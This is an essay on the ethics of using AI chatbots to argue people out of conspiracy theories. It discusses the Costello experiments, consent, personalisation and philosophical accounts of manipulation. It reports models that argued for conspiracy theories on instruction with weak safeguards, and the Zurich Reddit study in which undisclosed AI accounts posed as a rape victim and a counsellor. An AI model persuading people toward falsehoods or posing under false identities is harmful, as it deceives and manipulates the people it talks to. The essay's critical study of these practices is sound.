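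GPT-4o's safeguards also failed to prevent persuasion toward conspiracy theories. The standard version tried to argue for the theory in 97% of bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. In the fourth experiment, Gemini, Grok and Claude complied in between 88% and 97% of bunking conversations, while GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the rest, and belief fell by 14.0 points across all its bunking conversations. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A capable model can therefore usually decline instructions to mislead people.

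Ordinary users may also encounter weak safeguards when nobody has told the model to persuade them. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories as a casually curious user might. The safeguards varied markedly by chatbot and by theory, and seemed strongest for theories that were racist or concerned a national trauma such as 9/11. Companies have since replaced those models, but the pattern suggests that they had guarded against the theories most likely to embarrass them rather than against falsehood in general.

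The bunking experiments cannot rule out a similar explanation for GPT-5.2, or for GPT-4o when the researchers told it to be accurate. Because nearly all the theories were false, a model that followed the evidence would have behaved much like one that always sided with the official account. Researchers could test for this difference by telling each model to argue against MK-Ultra, a real conspiracy, and seeing whether it refused.

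## Testing whether people knew and agreed

Even an AI dialogue that contains only true statements can wrong people if they don't know its purpose. On the influential account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), influence is manipulative because it is hidden. The paper defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Susser and colleagues argue that this can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, roughly their ability to act on reasons they recognise as their own. The definition is about decisions, but it extends easily to beliefs, since people base their decisions on what they believe.

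### Hidden influence and open manipulation

Secrecy matters on this account because people can make allowances for an influence they know about. A shopper will discount a salesman's praise of the expensive model if she knows he earns commission, but not if she thinks he is another customer. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, adopt a version of this account and describe how rational persuasion and manipulation differ from the person's own point of view. Someone who has been rationally persuaded understands how and why their belief changed and can stand by the new one, while someone who discovers that they were manipulated feels "played".

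The main objection is that manipulation can happen in the open. Suppose the sister from the earlier example tells her brother, in front of the whole family, that their late mother would be ashamed of him for wasting money on pills. He sees exactly what she is doing and gives in anyway. Most people would call that manipulative. A defender of the account can reply that he was free to weigh the guilt trip like anything else, so he just acted on a bad reason. If he couldn't resist, the defender can add, she coerced him. This reply isn't convincing. People often recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty, and she didn't coerce him in the usual sense, because she took away none of his options.

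Secrecy alone does not make influence manipulative either. If she leaves a magazine open at an article about the failed trial, her brother may never learn that she put it there, but the article gives him a good reason without exploiting any weakness.

A persuader can therefore be fully open and still manipulate, perhaps because of its aim. But hiding the influence is a serious fault even when it isn't manipulative, because the person loses the chance to discount what they hear, ask who is behind it, or leave.

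### What the participants knew

Participants in the 2024 experiments knew they were in a study, because they had signed up for a paid survey and consented. They also knew that an AI had read their answers, since the researchers asked them whether it had summarised their view accurately. Before the conversation, the researchers told them they would be talking to an advanced AI. Costello and colleagues write that they did this to avoid deceiving anyone.

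The researchers do not seem to have told the original participants that the AI would try to change their minds. When Costello and colleagues told one group about that aim in their 2026 experiments, they treated this as a change from the original procedure. The researchers also described the AI to the original participants as neutral.

The model's first reply ended much of the secrecy. Anyone who had explained why they believed in aliens at a shopping mall, and then read several paragraphs about police procedure, could see that the AI disagreed. But they could not tell from the reply that the model would keep disagreeing whatever they answered, that it had been instructed to persuade them "very effectively", or that it had been given their confidence rating.

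Calling the AI neutral was worse than leaving its aim unmentioned. Participants who are told nothing about a speaker's aims can still be as suspicious as they usually are, but the word "neutral" gives them a reason not to be. The researchers could say that the model had no political side, but few people would call a mediator neutral if one party had told her in advance how the talks must end.

The hidden-influence account defines manipulation as covert influence that exploits a weakness. The dialogues were partly covert, but the experiments that removed the facts suggest that most of the effect depended on the arguments. The secrecy was a fault in how the researchers treated people, but it does not show that the dialogues were manipulative.

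### What people agreed to

Costello and colleagues obtained informed consent at the start of every study and debriefed all participants afterwards, including on the limitations of generative AI models. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the studies to be of minimal risk and classed them as exempt from full review.

A debriefing cannot provide consent retroactively, but it gives people a reason to reconsider. In Study 1, belief in the conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months. If the researchers debriefed people before the follow-ups and explained what the AI had been trying to do, this is decent evidence that people accepted the change once they knew. If that debriefing only warned that AI models make mistakes, the result shows only that a general warning did not undo the effect.

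Participants could also quit. Only 1.8% dropped out of Study 1 and 3.7% out of Study 2, and the researchers found no sign that the debunking dialogue led more people to quit than the chats about pets or firefighters did. But people who are paid to finish a survey have a reason to stay even if they dislike it, so the low dropout rate is weak evidence that participants didn't mind.

People who agree to take a survey have probably not agreed to have their worldview argued with. They expect the researchers to record their opinions, and have little reason to expect an attempt to change them. A person who called their theory "extremely important" to their worldview, and was less sure of it half an hour later, probably had not expected a survey to affect that belief.

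Yet people do not ask permission to disagree in ordinary conversation. If a man tells a colleague over lunch that the moon landing was faked, she can explain why she thinks he is wrong. It would be odd for him to complain that he had not consented, because he opened his view to a reply by voicing it. The participants had voiced their views too, although only because the researchers asked them to.

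The colleague doesn't need the man's permission to argue with him at lunch, partly because he knows who she is and has some idea of what she wants. He can also change the subject, and he might change her mind. The study's participants could reply, but the model would have kept arguing for its assigned conclusion whatever they wrote. Researchers also owe people more than lunch companions do, because they arrange the conversation for their own purposes and choose at random whose beliefs the model will challenge.

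The researchers could have addressed most of this complaint with one sentence before the conversation, telling people that the AI would argue against their theory and that they could stop and still be paid.

### The Reddit experiment

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, had agreed to be argued with: they post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In April 2025, the forum's moderators told its 3.8 million users that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on them for months, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

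The researchers used language models to write Reddit comments and posted them without saying so. They said they used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the models also used people's posting histories to tailor their arguments, and that the researchers contacted the moderators only after the study was over.

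The researchers said in their defence that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted and apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. This is their best point, because a good argument is equally good whoever writes it, provided the reader can assess it. But it does not apply to testimony, such as a comment that falsely claimed to come from a survivor of sexual assault. Readers who believe that claim will treat the comment as evidence of how a survivor sees the matter.

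The claim about feasibility is partly right. Experiments like those from 2024, in which people know they are talking to an AI, cannot show how undisclosed bots would fare on a real forum. But the Zurich researchers could still have asked the moderators first. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand, and listed earlier studies it had taken part in.

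The table compares what people knew and agreed to in the two cases.

| | 2024 experiments | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were talking to an AI? | Yes | No |
| Did they know they were in a study? | Yes | No |
| Did they expect someone to argue against their view? | Apparently not beforehand, but it was plain from the first reply | Yes, they had asked for it |
| What did they hear about the speaker? | That the AI was neutral | False identities, in some comments |
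| How did they learn more afterwards? | From the researchers' debriefing | From the moderators' announcement |

The Reddit users' invitation to argue did not excuse the Zurich researchers' secrecy, because the users had invited other people. The researchers hid who was speaking, why, and that a study was taking place. The 2024 participants' consent was also incomplete, but only because they were not plainly told the study's aim.

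The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The faculty's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university first replied that the risks were minimal and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It later emerged that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee that reviewed the project, and the university promised stricter reviews (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*).

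Reddit said it had known nothing about the experiment. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit removed the accounts and their comments and considered legal action, and that its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers apologised again, gave up publication and promised never to use the data. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), a university spokesperson said the researchers themselves had decided not to publish. But the researchers had already shared a preliminary write-up, and Retraction Watch kept a copy after public access to the original ended.

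The comments also harmed people who did not receive them. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Users who suspect that any moving personal story may be machine-written have reason to discount the real ones too.

### Four ways to use a debunking model

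Outside an experiment, people don't sign a consent form before talking to a chatbot. Whether they know what is happening and can refuse depends on how a company or public body sets up the system.

A debunking site that people visit by choice is the easiest case. Before visitors type anything, the operator should tell them that the model will argue against their theory, who runs and pays for it, and what happens to the conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest publishing the model's instructions and labelling its sources clearly, which would let visitors check whether it is allowed to concede a point. Visitors can refuse by closing the page. But few committed believers are likely to come, as the researchers acknowledge. They mention incentives and school exercises as ways to reach more people, but a pupil whose teacher assigns the conversation can't just close the page. The school would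 have to offer another exercise, or at least not base the mark on whether the pupil ended up agreeing.

Costello and colleagues also suggest that a search engine could answer queries about conspiracy theories with an AI-written summary, fitted to the exact search, that invites the user to respond. People who search have asked for information, but not necessarily for a rebuttal. Some don't believe the theory and may be writing an essay about it. The company should label the summary as an AI-written case against the theory, link to its sources, and publish how it decides which subjects get this treatment. Users can refuse the summaries if they can switch them off and the ordinary results remain on the page, but not if the company quietly removes or buries the pages they were looking for. The option to reply "no thanks" at the end of the summary would come too late, because in the 2026 experiments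 a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue.

They also propose an AI account that replies to people who share conspiracy theories on social media, to benefit both the poster and other readers. The reply itself should state that an AI wrote it, who operates the account and that its purpose is to correct such posts. A note on the account's profile is not enough, because most readers will never open the profile. The poster can block the account, but only after the first reply has appeared where their friends can see it. Human strangers also reply uninvited, and anyone who posts in public has to expect some disagreement. But an automated account can reply to thousands of people a day, so it should stop after one reply unless the person answers, and stay out of communities that do not want it. Honest labels would have removed the deception in the Zurich experiment, but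 the comments would still have broken the forum's rule against AI-generated posts.

A companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship or romance, is the hardest case. Jones and Bergen warn that people who treat a model as a colleague or partner may come to trust it and defer to it, and that an advertiser could pay to control its biases. A company that has its companion chatbot steer users away from conspiracy theories would have to tell them, when the subject comes up, which views the chatbot promotes and on whose behalf. Users cannot be expected to remember a line in the terms of service after months of affectionate conversation.

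Refusing is also hard here, because users lose the companion if they delete the app and may not notice gradual steering in time to object to it. A setting that turns off the persuasion but keeps the companion would make refusal a real option. The companion could still disagree with its user. If a user brings up a theory and the chatbot disagrees openly and gives its reasons, that is close to what a good friend would do. It is objectionable for a company to use the user's attachment to change their beliefs a little at a time.

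### Disclosure as respect and as protection

In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling people in advance that the dialogues were meant to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Debunkers who hide this aim can therefore no longer defend doing so by claiming that disclosure would clearly make the dialogues ineffective.

One would also expect this result if the arguments persuaded people. A defence lawyer's alibi evidence is no weaker because the jury knows which side she is on. Someone who knows that the AI is meant to change their mind can read its arguments more critically and still find them convincing, and their change of mind is then more fully their own.

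The same result suggests that labels will do little to protect people from dishonest persuaders. Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade them does not help readers much if they cannot tell invented evidence from real evidence. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 about difficult questions had read a warning that it might be wrong, and it still talked most of them into its wrong answers. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that some kinds of disclosure may do more. People have more reason to distrust a source's claims when they are told it is slanted than when they are told only that it wants to persuade them.

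Disclosure can also protect people by letting them leave before the conversation starts. The experiment on announcing the aim could not measure well how many would leave, because its participants were paid to continue. A public website could test this by telling a random half of its visitors that the chatbot will try to change their minds, then counting how many in each half talk to it.

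## Testing how the arguments were chosen for each person

Someone can know that a chatbot will try to change their mind, and agree to talk to it, without knowing how it chooses its arguments. It may choose them to answer what the person has said, or to suit the kind of person they are. Both practices are called personalisation, but they raise different objections.

### One rebuttal, tailored in two ways

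Suppose a man believes NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the film, even though the moon has no air. The answer is that NASA held the flag out with a horizontal rod through its top, and the cloth swung when the astronauts twisted the pole.

A chatbot that tailors its arguments to a person's reasons tells him about the rod because he brought up the flag. If he had asked why the photographs show no stars, it would have explained that a camera set for bright sunlight cannot pick up their faint light.

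A chatbot that tailors its arguments to a person's traits starts from a profile. In this case, the man is 61, served in the army, and scores high on a questionnaire about loyalty. The chatbot also tells him about the rod, but adds that nearly all the men who walked on the moon had served in the armed forces, and asks whether he is really prepared to call them liars.

We can test whether the chatbot is tailoring its reply to the man's reasons or to his traits by imagining a change to one at a time. If it would have replied differently to a different reason from him, it is tailoring to reasons. If it would have replied differently to a young teacher who gave the same reason, it is tailoring to traits. The distinction matters because the rod bears on whether the film is genuine, while his army service does not. If the remark about liars moves him, it works through his loyalty.

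Some cases are less clear, but what matters is how the model uses information about a person, not where it got it. If the man is an electrician, a chatbot might use an example from his trade to explain how the camera worked. That uses a trait, but only to help him follow a relevant reason. A stated reason can also expose a weakness. Someone may distrust official accounts because the army lied about how their brother died. A chatbot could address the official lies, or it could say that their brother would be disappointed in them. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that conversation lets a model adjust manipulative strategies to each reply, so a model can learn a person's weaknesses without a profile.

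### What the debunking model had to work with

Costello and colleagues designed the 2024 dialogues around people's reasons, and the published instruction gave the model no one's age, politics or personality.

The belief rating is a borderline case because it could help a persuader decide how hard to push, but it isn't evidence about whether the theory is true. A model might try only to raise a doubt with someone who rates their belief at 95, but try to get someone at 55 to reject the theory outright. This is a minor concern, since people make similar adjustments when they hear how sure a friend sounds.

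Although the phrase "based on their own reasoning" pointed the model towards people's reasons, the instruction would also have allowed guilt, flattery or appeals to identity. It didn't prohibit them, and "very effectively persuade" gave the model grounds to use whatever would work. People also mention their jobs, illnesses and faith when they explain what they believe. MIT Sloan describes the model as adapting its strategy to each participant, which could mean finding better evidence or finding emotional vulnerabilities.

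In practice, the model relied mainly on evidence and argument, partly because of how the researchers framed the task and partly because of GPT-4 Turbo's own tendencies. Another model given the same instruction might have behaved differently.

### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they know their opponent's personal traits. They had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information to craft arguments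 that are more likely to persuade".

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
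| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than the human baseline. Testing whether the data caused this advantage requires comparing GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The 2025 paper reported that the difference between these two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that figure to a calculation error and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the estimated advantage of 48.7% has an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

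The corrected result is too imprecise to show whether personal data helped. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the interval includes both no advantage and a very large one. Other findings in the paper also give little sign of an effect. Language analysis found that GPT-4's writing was very similar with and without the data. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, even the advantage over a human opponent was not statistically significant.

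The debates also included a rebuttal stage in which GPT-4 answered its opponent's arguments, whether or not it had personal data about them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding personal data to a model that can already respond to what people say. The debates don't closely match the debunking dialogues, though, because participants might not have believed the side they were defending.

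Larger studies have found little benefit from fitting messages to people's demographic or psychological traits. Jones and Bergen cite research in which this practice, called microtargeting, gave only a limited advantage. In one of these experiments, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for more than 8,000 people. Messages fitted to personal data were no more persuasive on average than messages written without it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and concluded that a model's training and instructions mattered more than personalisation.

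Persuasion can work on particular groups even when its average effect is small. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) describes a study of Facebook adverts before the 2018 elections in Texas. The adverts barely affected turnout overall, but those about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts. A companion chatbot could also build a much more detailed profile of someone from months of conversation than a handful of survey answers provides.

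Debunkers would therefore probably lose little persuasive power if they stopped tailoring arguments to people's traits. Such tailoring can still be harmful when it fails to persuade. For example, a chatbot that plays on a veteran's loyalty treats him badly even if he doesn't change his mind.

### Leaving out true evidence

A model that uses only people's reasons must still select which facts to mention. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. Everything Anna says is true and relevant, but she deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development because they would make Bob wary of her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to be wary.

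Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out, because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

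Bob presumably wants to base his decision on everything he would consider relevant, but Anna has secretly chosen what he gets to consider. He cannot make up for what is missing because he does not know that anything is. On Breakey's view, she disregards his consent, his ability to reason, and his right to run his own life.

The debunking dialogues meet some of these conditions. For example, a participant thinks the US government staged 9/11 because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. The model explains that steel weakens before it melts, but does not mention the US military's 1962 plan to stage attacks and blame Cuba. Many people would count that plan as evidence for the theory, and GPT-4 Turbo very probably encountered it in training. The researchers aimed to persuade, and they had good reason to think the theory false. They had also described the AI as neutral, so the participant had no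 reason to expect a one-sided case.

The fourth condition is harder to establish, because we can't tell from an omission alone why something was left out. Breakey exempts persuaders who put their best points first because time is short, and those who don't repeat evidence the other person already knows. The participant asked about steel, so it was natural to discuss it. But Breakey adds that lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long discussion, and the model had three rounds with hundreds of words in each. The model did sometimes concede points, as in the Miami conversation.

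A debunking site could remove much of the problem by announcing its purpose. Visitors would then know, as jurors do, that they may not be hearing all the evidence.

Breakey also points out that a belief based on half the evidence is fragile. If the participant hears about the 1962 plan from a friend, they may return to the theory and conclude that the AI hid something from them. The 2024 follow-ups did not test what happened when people came across evidence the model had left out. It would be safer for the model to bring up the best true evidence for the theory and explain why it is not enough.

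Mitchell and Douglas, whose four conditions for rational persuasion McKenna quotes, argue that persuasion can meet all four and still be wrong. In an example they take from the philosopher Claudia Mills, a politician promises jobs in a conservative blue-collar neighbourhood and does not mention his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his plan to cut medical research on AIDS.

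Mills thought this was acceptable because nobody can cover every subject in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician leaves out whatever would lose him votes, even if the audience cares about it a great deal. His listeners may come away with a misleading picture, and he arguably treats them as tools for getting elected.

On this view, choosing reasons for their effect is wrong when they are not the most relevant ones. In a debunking dialogue, the most effective reasons will often be the most relevant, because people change their minds when someone answers the point that convinced them. But if a participant offers both a blurry photograph and a real gap in the official record, a model set up only to win the argument could spend all three rounds on the photograph and never address the gap.

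Mitchell and Douglas also object to paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. In their example, Daphne has seen that a shop is closed but tells Charles its usual hours so that he will think it is open. Instructing the AI to debunk theories encouraged paltering whenever a participant named a true one. In their remaining case, Alice gives Bertha, an acquaintance, uninvited arguments about whether to end her pregnancy. The objection is that Alice lacks standing, meaning that it isn't her place to persuade Bertha at all. This objection is weaker for most conspiracy theories, since anyone may discuss whether NASA went to the moon.

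None of this makes wanting to persuade someone wrong in itself. Mitchell and Douglas describe a climate expert who hopes to convince a sceptic and sets out the evidence on both sides, confident that it favours her view. The researchers could have asked the model to persuade in that way.

### Caring only about the effect

Other philosophers focus on the persuader's attitude rather than on any particular omission. Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that a manipulator need not bypass or weaken anyone's ability to reason. On his account, influence is manipulative when it does not track reasons. A manipulator may give someone excellent reasons, but only because they serve the manipulator's purpose, and would have used bad ones if those had served it better.

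The instruction to "very effectively persuade" does badly on this test, because it required the model to argue against MK-Ultra, which was real, just as it argued against aliens in a shopping mall. The arguments may have reflected the reasons for and against each theory better than the instruction did, since the dialogues seemed to work less well against plausible theories.

Defence lawyers are a difficulty for Gorin's account, because their conclusions don't depend on the evidence either, and few people would call them all manipulators. However, a defence lawyer works in a system where everyone knows her role and another lawyer argues the other side. The participants in the AI dialogues did not know the AI's role and had no one else to argue the other side.

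Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, describes manipulation as careless influence. On his view, manipulators want a certain effect and don't care whether their method helps the other person see the reasons for it. They don't have to intend harm or hide what they are doing. A company that tests a hundred slogans and keeps whichever sells most would fit this description, even if the winning slogan happened to be informative.

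Taken alone, the instruction to "very effectively persuade" clearly shows such indifference, because it specifies a result without requiring insight. But the researchers also asked for a conversation that let people reflect on their beliefs, and they ran the experiment to find out whether good evidence could change minds. This shows some concern for insight, although they ranked it below the result in the opening line. Their later no-facts condition fits Klenk's description better, because they told the model to persuade people without giving reasons.

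Robert Noggle's account is more favorable to the researchers. In his early work, he held that people manipulate someone when they try to lead that person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they themselves see as the right standards. Someone who sincerely tries to bring another person closer to the truth is therefore not manipulating them. Costello and colleagues thought that most of the theories were false, so trying to lower belief in those theories was not manipulation on this account. Trying to lower belief in MK-Ultra, a true theory, would count as manipulation if they knew that the model would produce arguments against true theories as well.

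This standard excuses too much when the speaker is sincere. It would clear a cult recruiter who believes everything he says, whatever methods he uses on lonely people. Mitchell and Douglas report a later version of Noggle's account that handles such methods better. On that version, a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake, such as giving a reason more weight than it deserves. The recruiter is manipulative if he gets people to treat his friendliness as evidence. A debunker would also be manipulative if he used compliments to make a weak rebuttal seem decisive, even if the conspiracy theory is false.

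### The same words with a different aim

In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell about as much when they told the model to inform people as when they told it to persuade them. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes informing from persuading by the communicator's intention and whether they are steering people in a particular direction. By that distinction, one conversation could inform and another persuade even if both contained the same words. The table shows what each account implies for a debunking dialogue under the two instructions.

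| Account | What makes influence wrong | Instruction to persuade | Instruction to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakey | Hiding true evidence from someone who expects the whole case | Wrong if the model hides such evidence | Not rational manipulation, because nobody aims to persuade |
| Mitchell and Douglas | Choosing reasons for effect over relevance | Wrong when effective reasons are not the relevant ones | Not persuasion at all |
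| Gorin | Influence that does not track reasons | Suspect, because the conclusion is fixed | Acceptable if the model follows the evidence |
| Klenk | Indifference to whether people see the reasons | Suspect, though other parts of the instruction help | Acceptable if the aim is understanding |
| Noggle's early account | Leading people away from the persuader's own standards | Acceptable for theories the researchers think false | Acceptable |

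The verdict can change even when a participant would have read exactly the same replies. This may seem absurd, but ordinary life has similar cases. Suppose two mechanics truthfully tell a driver that she needs new brakes. The first would have told her if the brakes were fine, while the second earns a commission and would have recommended new ones either way. Both give her the same good advice, but she can rely only on the first, and she would have a fair complaint if she learned how the second decides.

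The complaint is about what the mechanic would have done if the facts had been different. Likewise, the two instructions may produce similar replies about the moon landing, where the evidence is overwhelming, but very different replies about MK-Ultra. A model that informs people should agree that the CIA ran the project, while a model that persuades effectively has to find an argument against this. Since most participants named false theories, an average across all participants would hardly show this difference.

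The conversations in the experiment were not identical, since the informing model did less to build rapport. Researchers could compare the two instructions where their effects are most likely to differ, using true theories and participants who raise a point the model cannot answer. If the persuading model conceded as readily as the informing one, the instruction to persuade would matter much less.

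El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the puzzle by judging only a model's outputs, so identical conversations get the same verdict. This method is practical because anyone with the transcripts can apply it. But a transcript does not show what the model would have said to someone with a better argument, and it may not show what the model left out. A reviewer needs both the transcripts and the instructions of a debunking system to judge it fairly.

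### Whose aim counts

If aims matter, someone has to have them, and in a debunking dialogue that could be the researchers or the model. In Breakey's example, Anna wants to persuade Bob, knows the awkward facts and decides to hide them. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers wanted to persuade people, but the model chose the facts in each conversation, and it may not have wanted anything. A strict reader could conclude that nobody met all five conditions, even if a participant was treated exactly as Bob was.

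One response is to infer the model's aim from its behaviour. Jones and Bergen describe approaches that define intention by a system's behaviour or training. Jones and Bergen use the term "strategic deception" only for a model whose deception depends on its instructions or rewards. A model could similarly count as hiding evidence if it mentions the 1962 plan when asked to inform people but omits it when asked to persuade them. Researchers can test for this without settling whether the model has a mind. Models also differ in how they carry out the same instruction, as GPT-5.2's refusals to argue for conspiracy theories showed.

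Another response is to drop the requirement for an intention, as Klenk (2022) does in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, which argues that technology can manipulate people without having intentions. A participant could then complain about how a conversation worked without first identifying a manipulator. This doesn't settle who is responsible, and a model cannot meaningfully apologise or pay compensation.

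The researchers are the obvious people to hold responsible for the 2024 dialogues, because they wrote the instruction, chose the model and described it as neutral. They cannot excuse an omission by saying they did not foresee it, since they asked for effective persuasion and left the means open. Someone who hires a salesman on commission and tells him only to close the sale is partly responsible for how he closes it. The researchers wanted to learn something about belief, which was a good motive, but the model was following their instruction rather than that motive.

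Outside an experiment, the deployer's aim also matters, but only if it affects what the chatbot says. Suppose a social media company adopts the researchers' chatbot because advertisers dislike conspiracy theories. That motive is not noble, but it need not make the conversations manipulative, just as a doctor who works mainly for the money can still give honest advice. If the company still instructs the chatbot to inform people accurately and concede good points, its motive does not harm users.

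The company could also measure which replies lower belief the most and retrain the chatbot to produce more of them. It would then be choosing arguments by their effect, even if the written instruction still asked only for accurate information. On Klenk's account, this indifference makes influence manipulative, and reading the instruction would not reveal it. A company that publishes its chatbot's instructions should therefore also publish what it rewards the chatbot for.

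## Testing whether it is disrespectful to correct someone for their own good

Publishing a chatbot's instructions and rewards would let people see how it argues with them, but some would still object to being corrected at all. In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues decided in advance that participants should come to believe less in whichever theory they named, and did not ask them whether they wanted help with their beliefs. A critic could call this benevolent manipulation. Even if the researchers had removed every hidden aim and misleading omission, the critic could still call it paternalism, because one group would be managing another group's beliefs for that group's own good.

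The dialogues fit the definition of epistemic paternalism only loosely, because they interfered very little. Nobody stopped the participants from reading or hearing anything, and the model only added arguments to those they already knew. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill, a famous critic of paternalism, considered reasoning with people and persuading them permissible ways to influence them.

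Debunkers may also have aims other than the good of the person they correct. Costello and colleagues wanted to learn how belief works, and a health agency that argues with a parent about vaccines may mainly want to protect other people's children. An agency with that motive is not being paternalistic towards the parent, though it may wrong the parent in another way.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

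Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the persuader acts out of distrust of the other person's ability to think and decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to settle.

McKenna discusses Tsai's example of Claire, who is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy. Her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. The arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them. But Tsai thinks reasons offered at the wrong time or in the wrong way make it harder for her to engage with what matters most in the choice. She has to cope with her father's pressure as well as weigh his arguments. McKenna adds the case of Craig, whose doctor keeps recommending a device for his chronic condition. The doctor controls Craig's access to treatment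 but can say little about what the device is like to live with.

The debunkers' timing was better than Peter's. Participants wrote out their own reasons before the model replied, and most of the theories had been around for years, so people had already had time to think about them. The experiment that began three days after the Trump shooting is closer to Claire's case, since many participants were probably still making up their minds.

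The debunkers also had more right to speak. Whether a shooting was staged is a public matter, unlike someone's choice of career, and a false answer can hurt others, for example when believers harass bereaved families. Tsai's worry applies more strongly to a patient who thinks doctors are hiding a cure for cancer and is choosing a treatment based on that theory.

It is harder to say whether the researchers distrusted the participants. They suspected that believers would respond to the right evidence, which is a more trusting view of believers than the older one in psychology. They could also think someone was wrong about one event without thinking that person couldn't weigh evidence. But they showed less trust in their instruction to the model than in their hypothesis, because the instruction made no allowance for a participant who turned out to be right.

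Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can wrong someone, but thinks it is wrong when it goes against that person's will. On this account, Peter wrongs Claire if she doesn't want his arguments, however highly he thinks of her judgement. A debunker who privately thinks believers are fools does not wrong a believer in this way if the believer has asked for a debate. Davis's account is easier to apply, since debunkers may not recognise their own condescension but can ask people what they want. The participants in the 2024 study could stop at any time, but they had no chance to accept or refuse the aim of reducing their belief.

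In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall raises a problem that even well-meaning persuaders face with beliefs that people maintain largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to friends, and that they or their friends also treat as proof of good judgement. Suppose a man met most of his friends through a group that thinks the US government staged 9/11. A chatbot that discusses only the evidence about steel ignores the friendships he could lose, which Marshall would call insensitive. If it tells him that he believes the theory because of his friends, it insults his intelligence. If it tries to make disbelief feel socially safer without mentioning his friends, it manipulates him.

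Marshall says he favours persuasion and thinks it can be justified, all things considered. But he claims it is disrespectful unless something, such as fully informed consent, removes the disrespect. If persuasion is justified only because the stakes are high, the persuader may still owe the other person an apology.

The main risk in the 2024 dialogues was insensitivity, since the model responded to people's evidence but did little to address what the theory meant to them. This probably mattered little for many participants, because they had no group to lose. It mattered more for those who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, and their belief also fell the least.

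### Why silence can be condescending

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defends persuasion by looking at what happens when people hold back from it. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but decides that she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing, though he will give the same arguments to his university audience.

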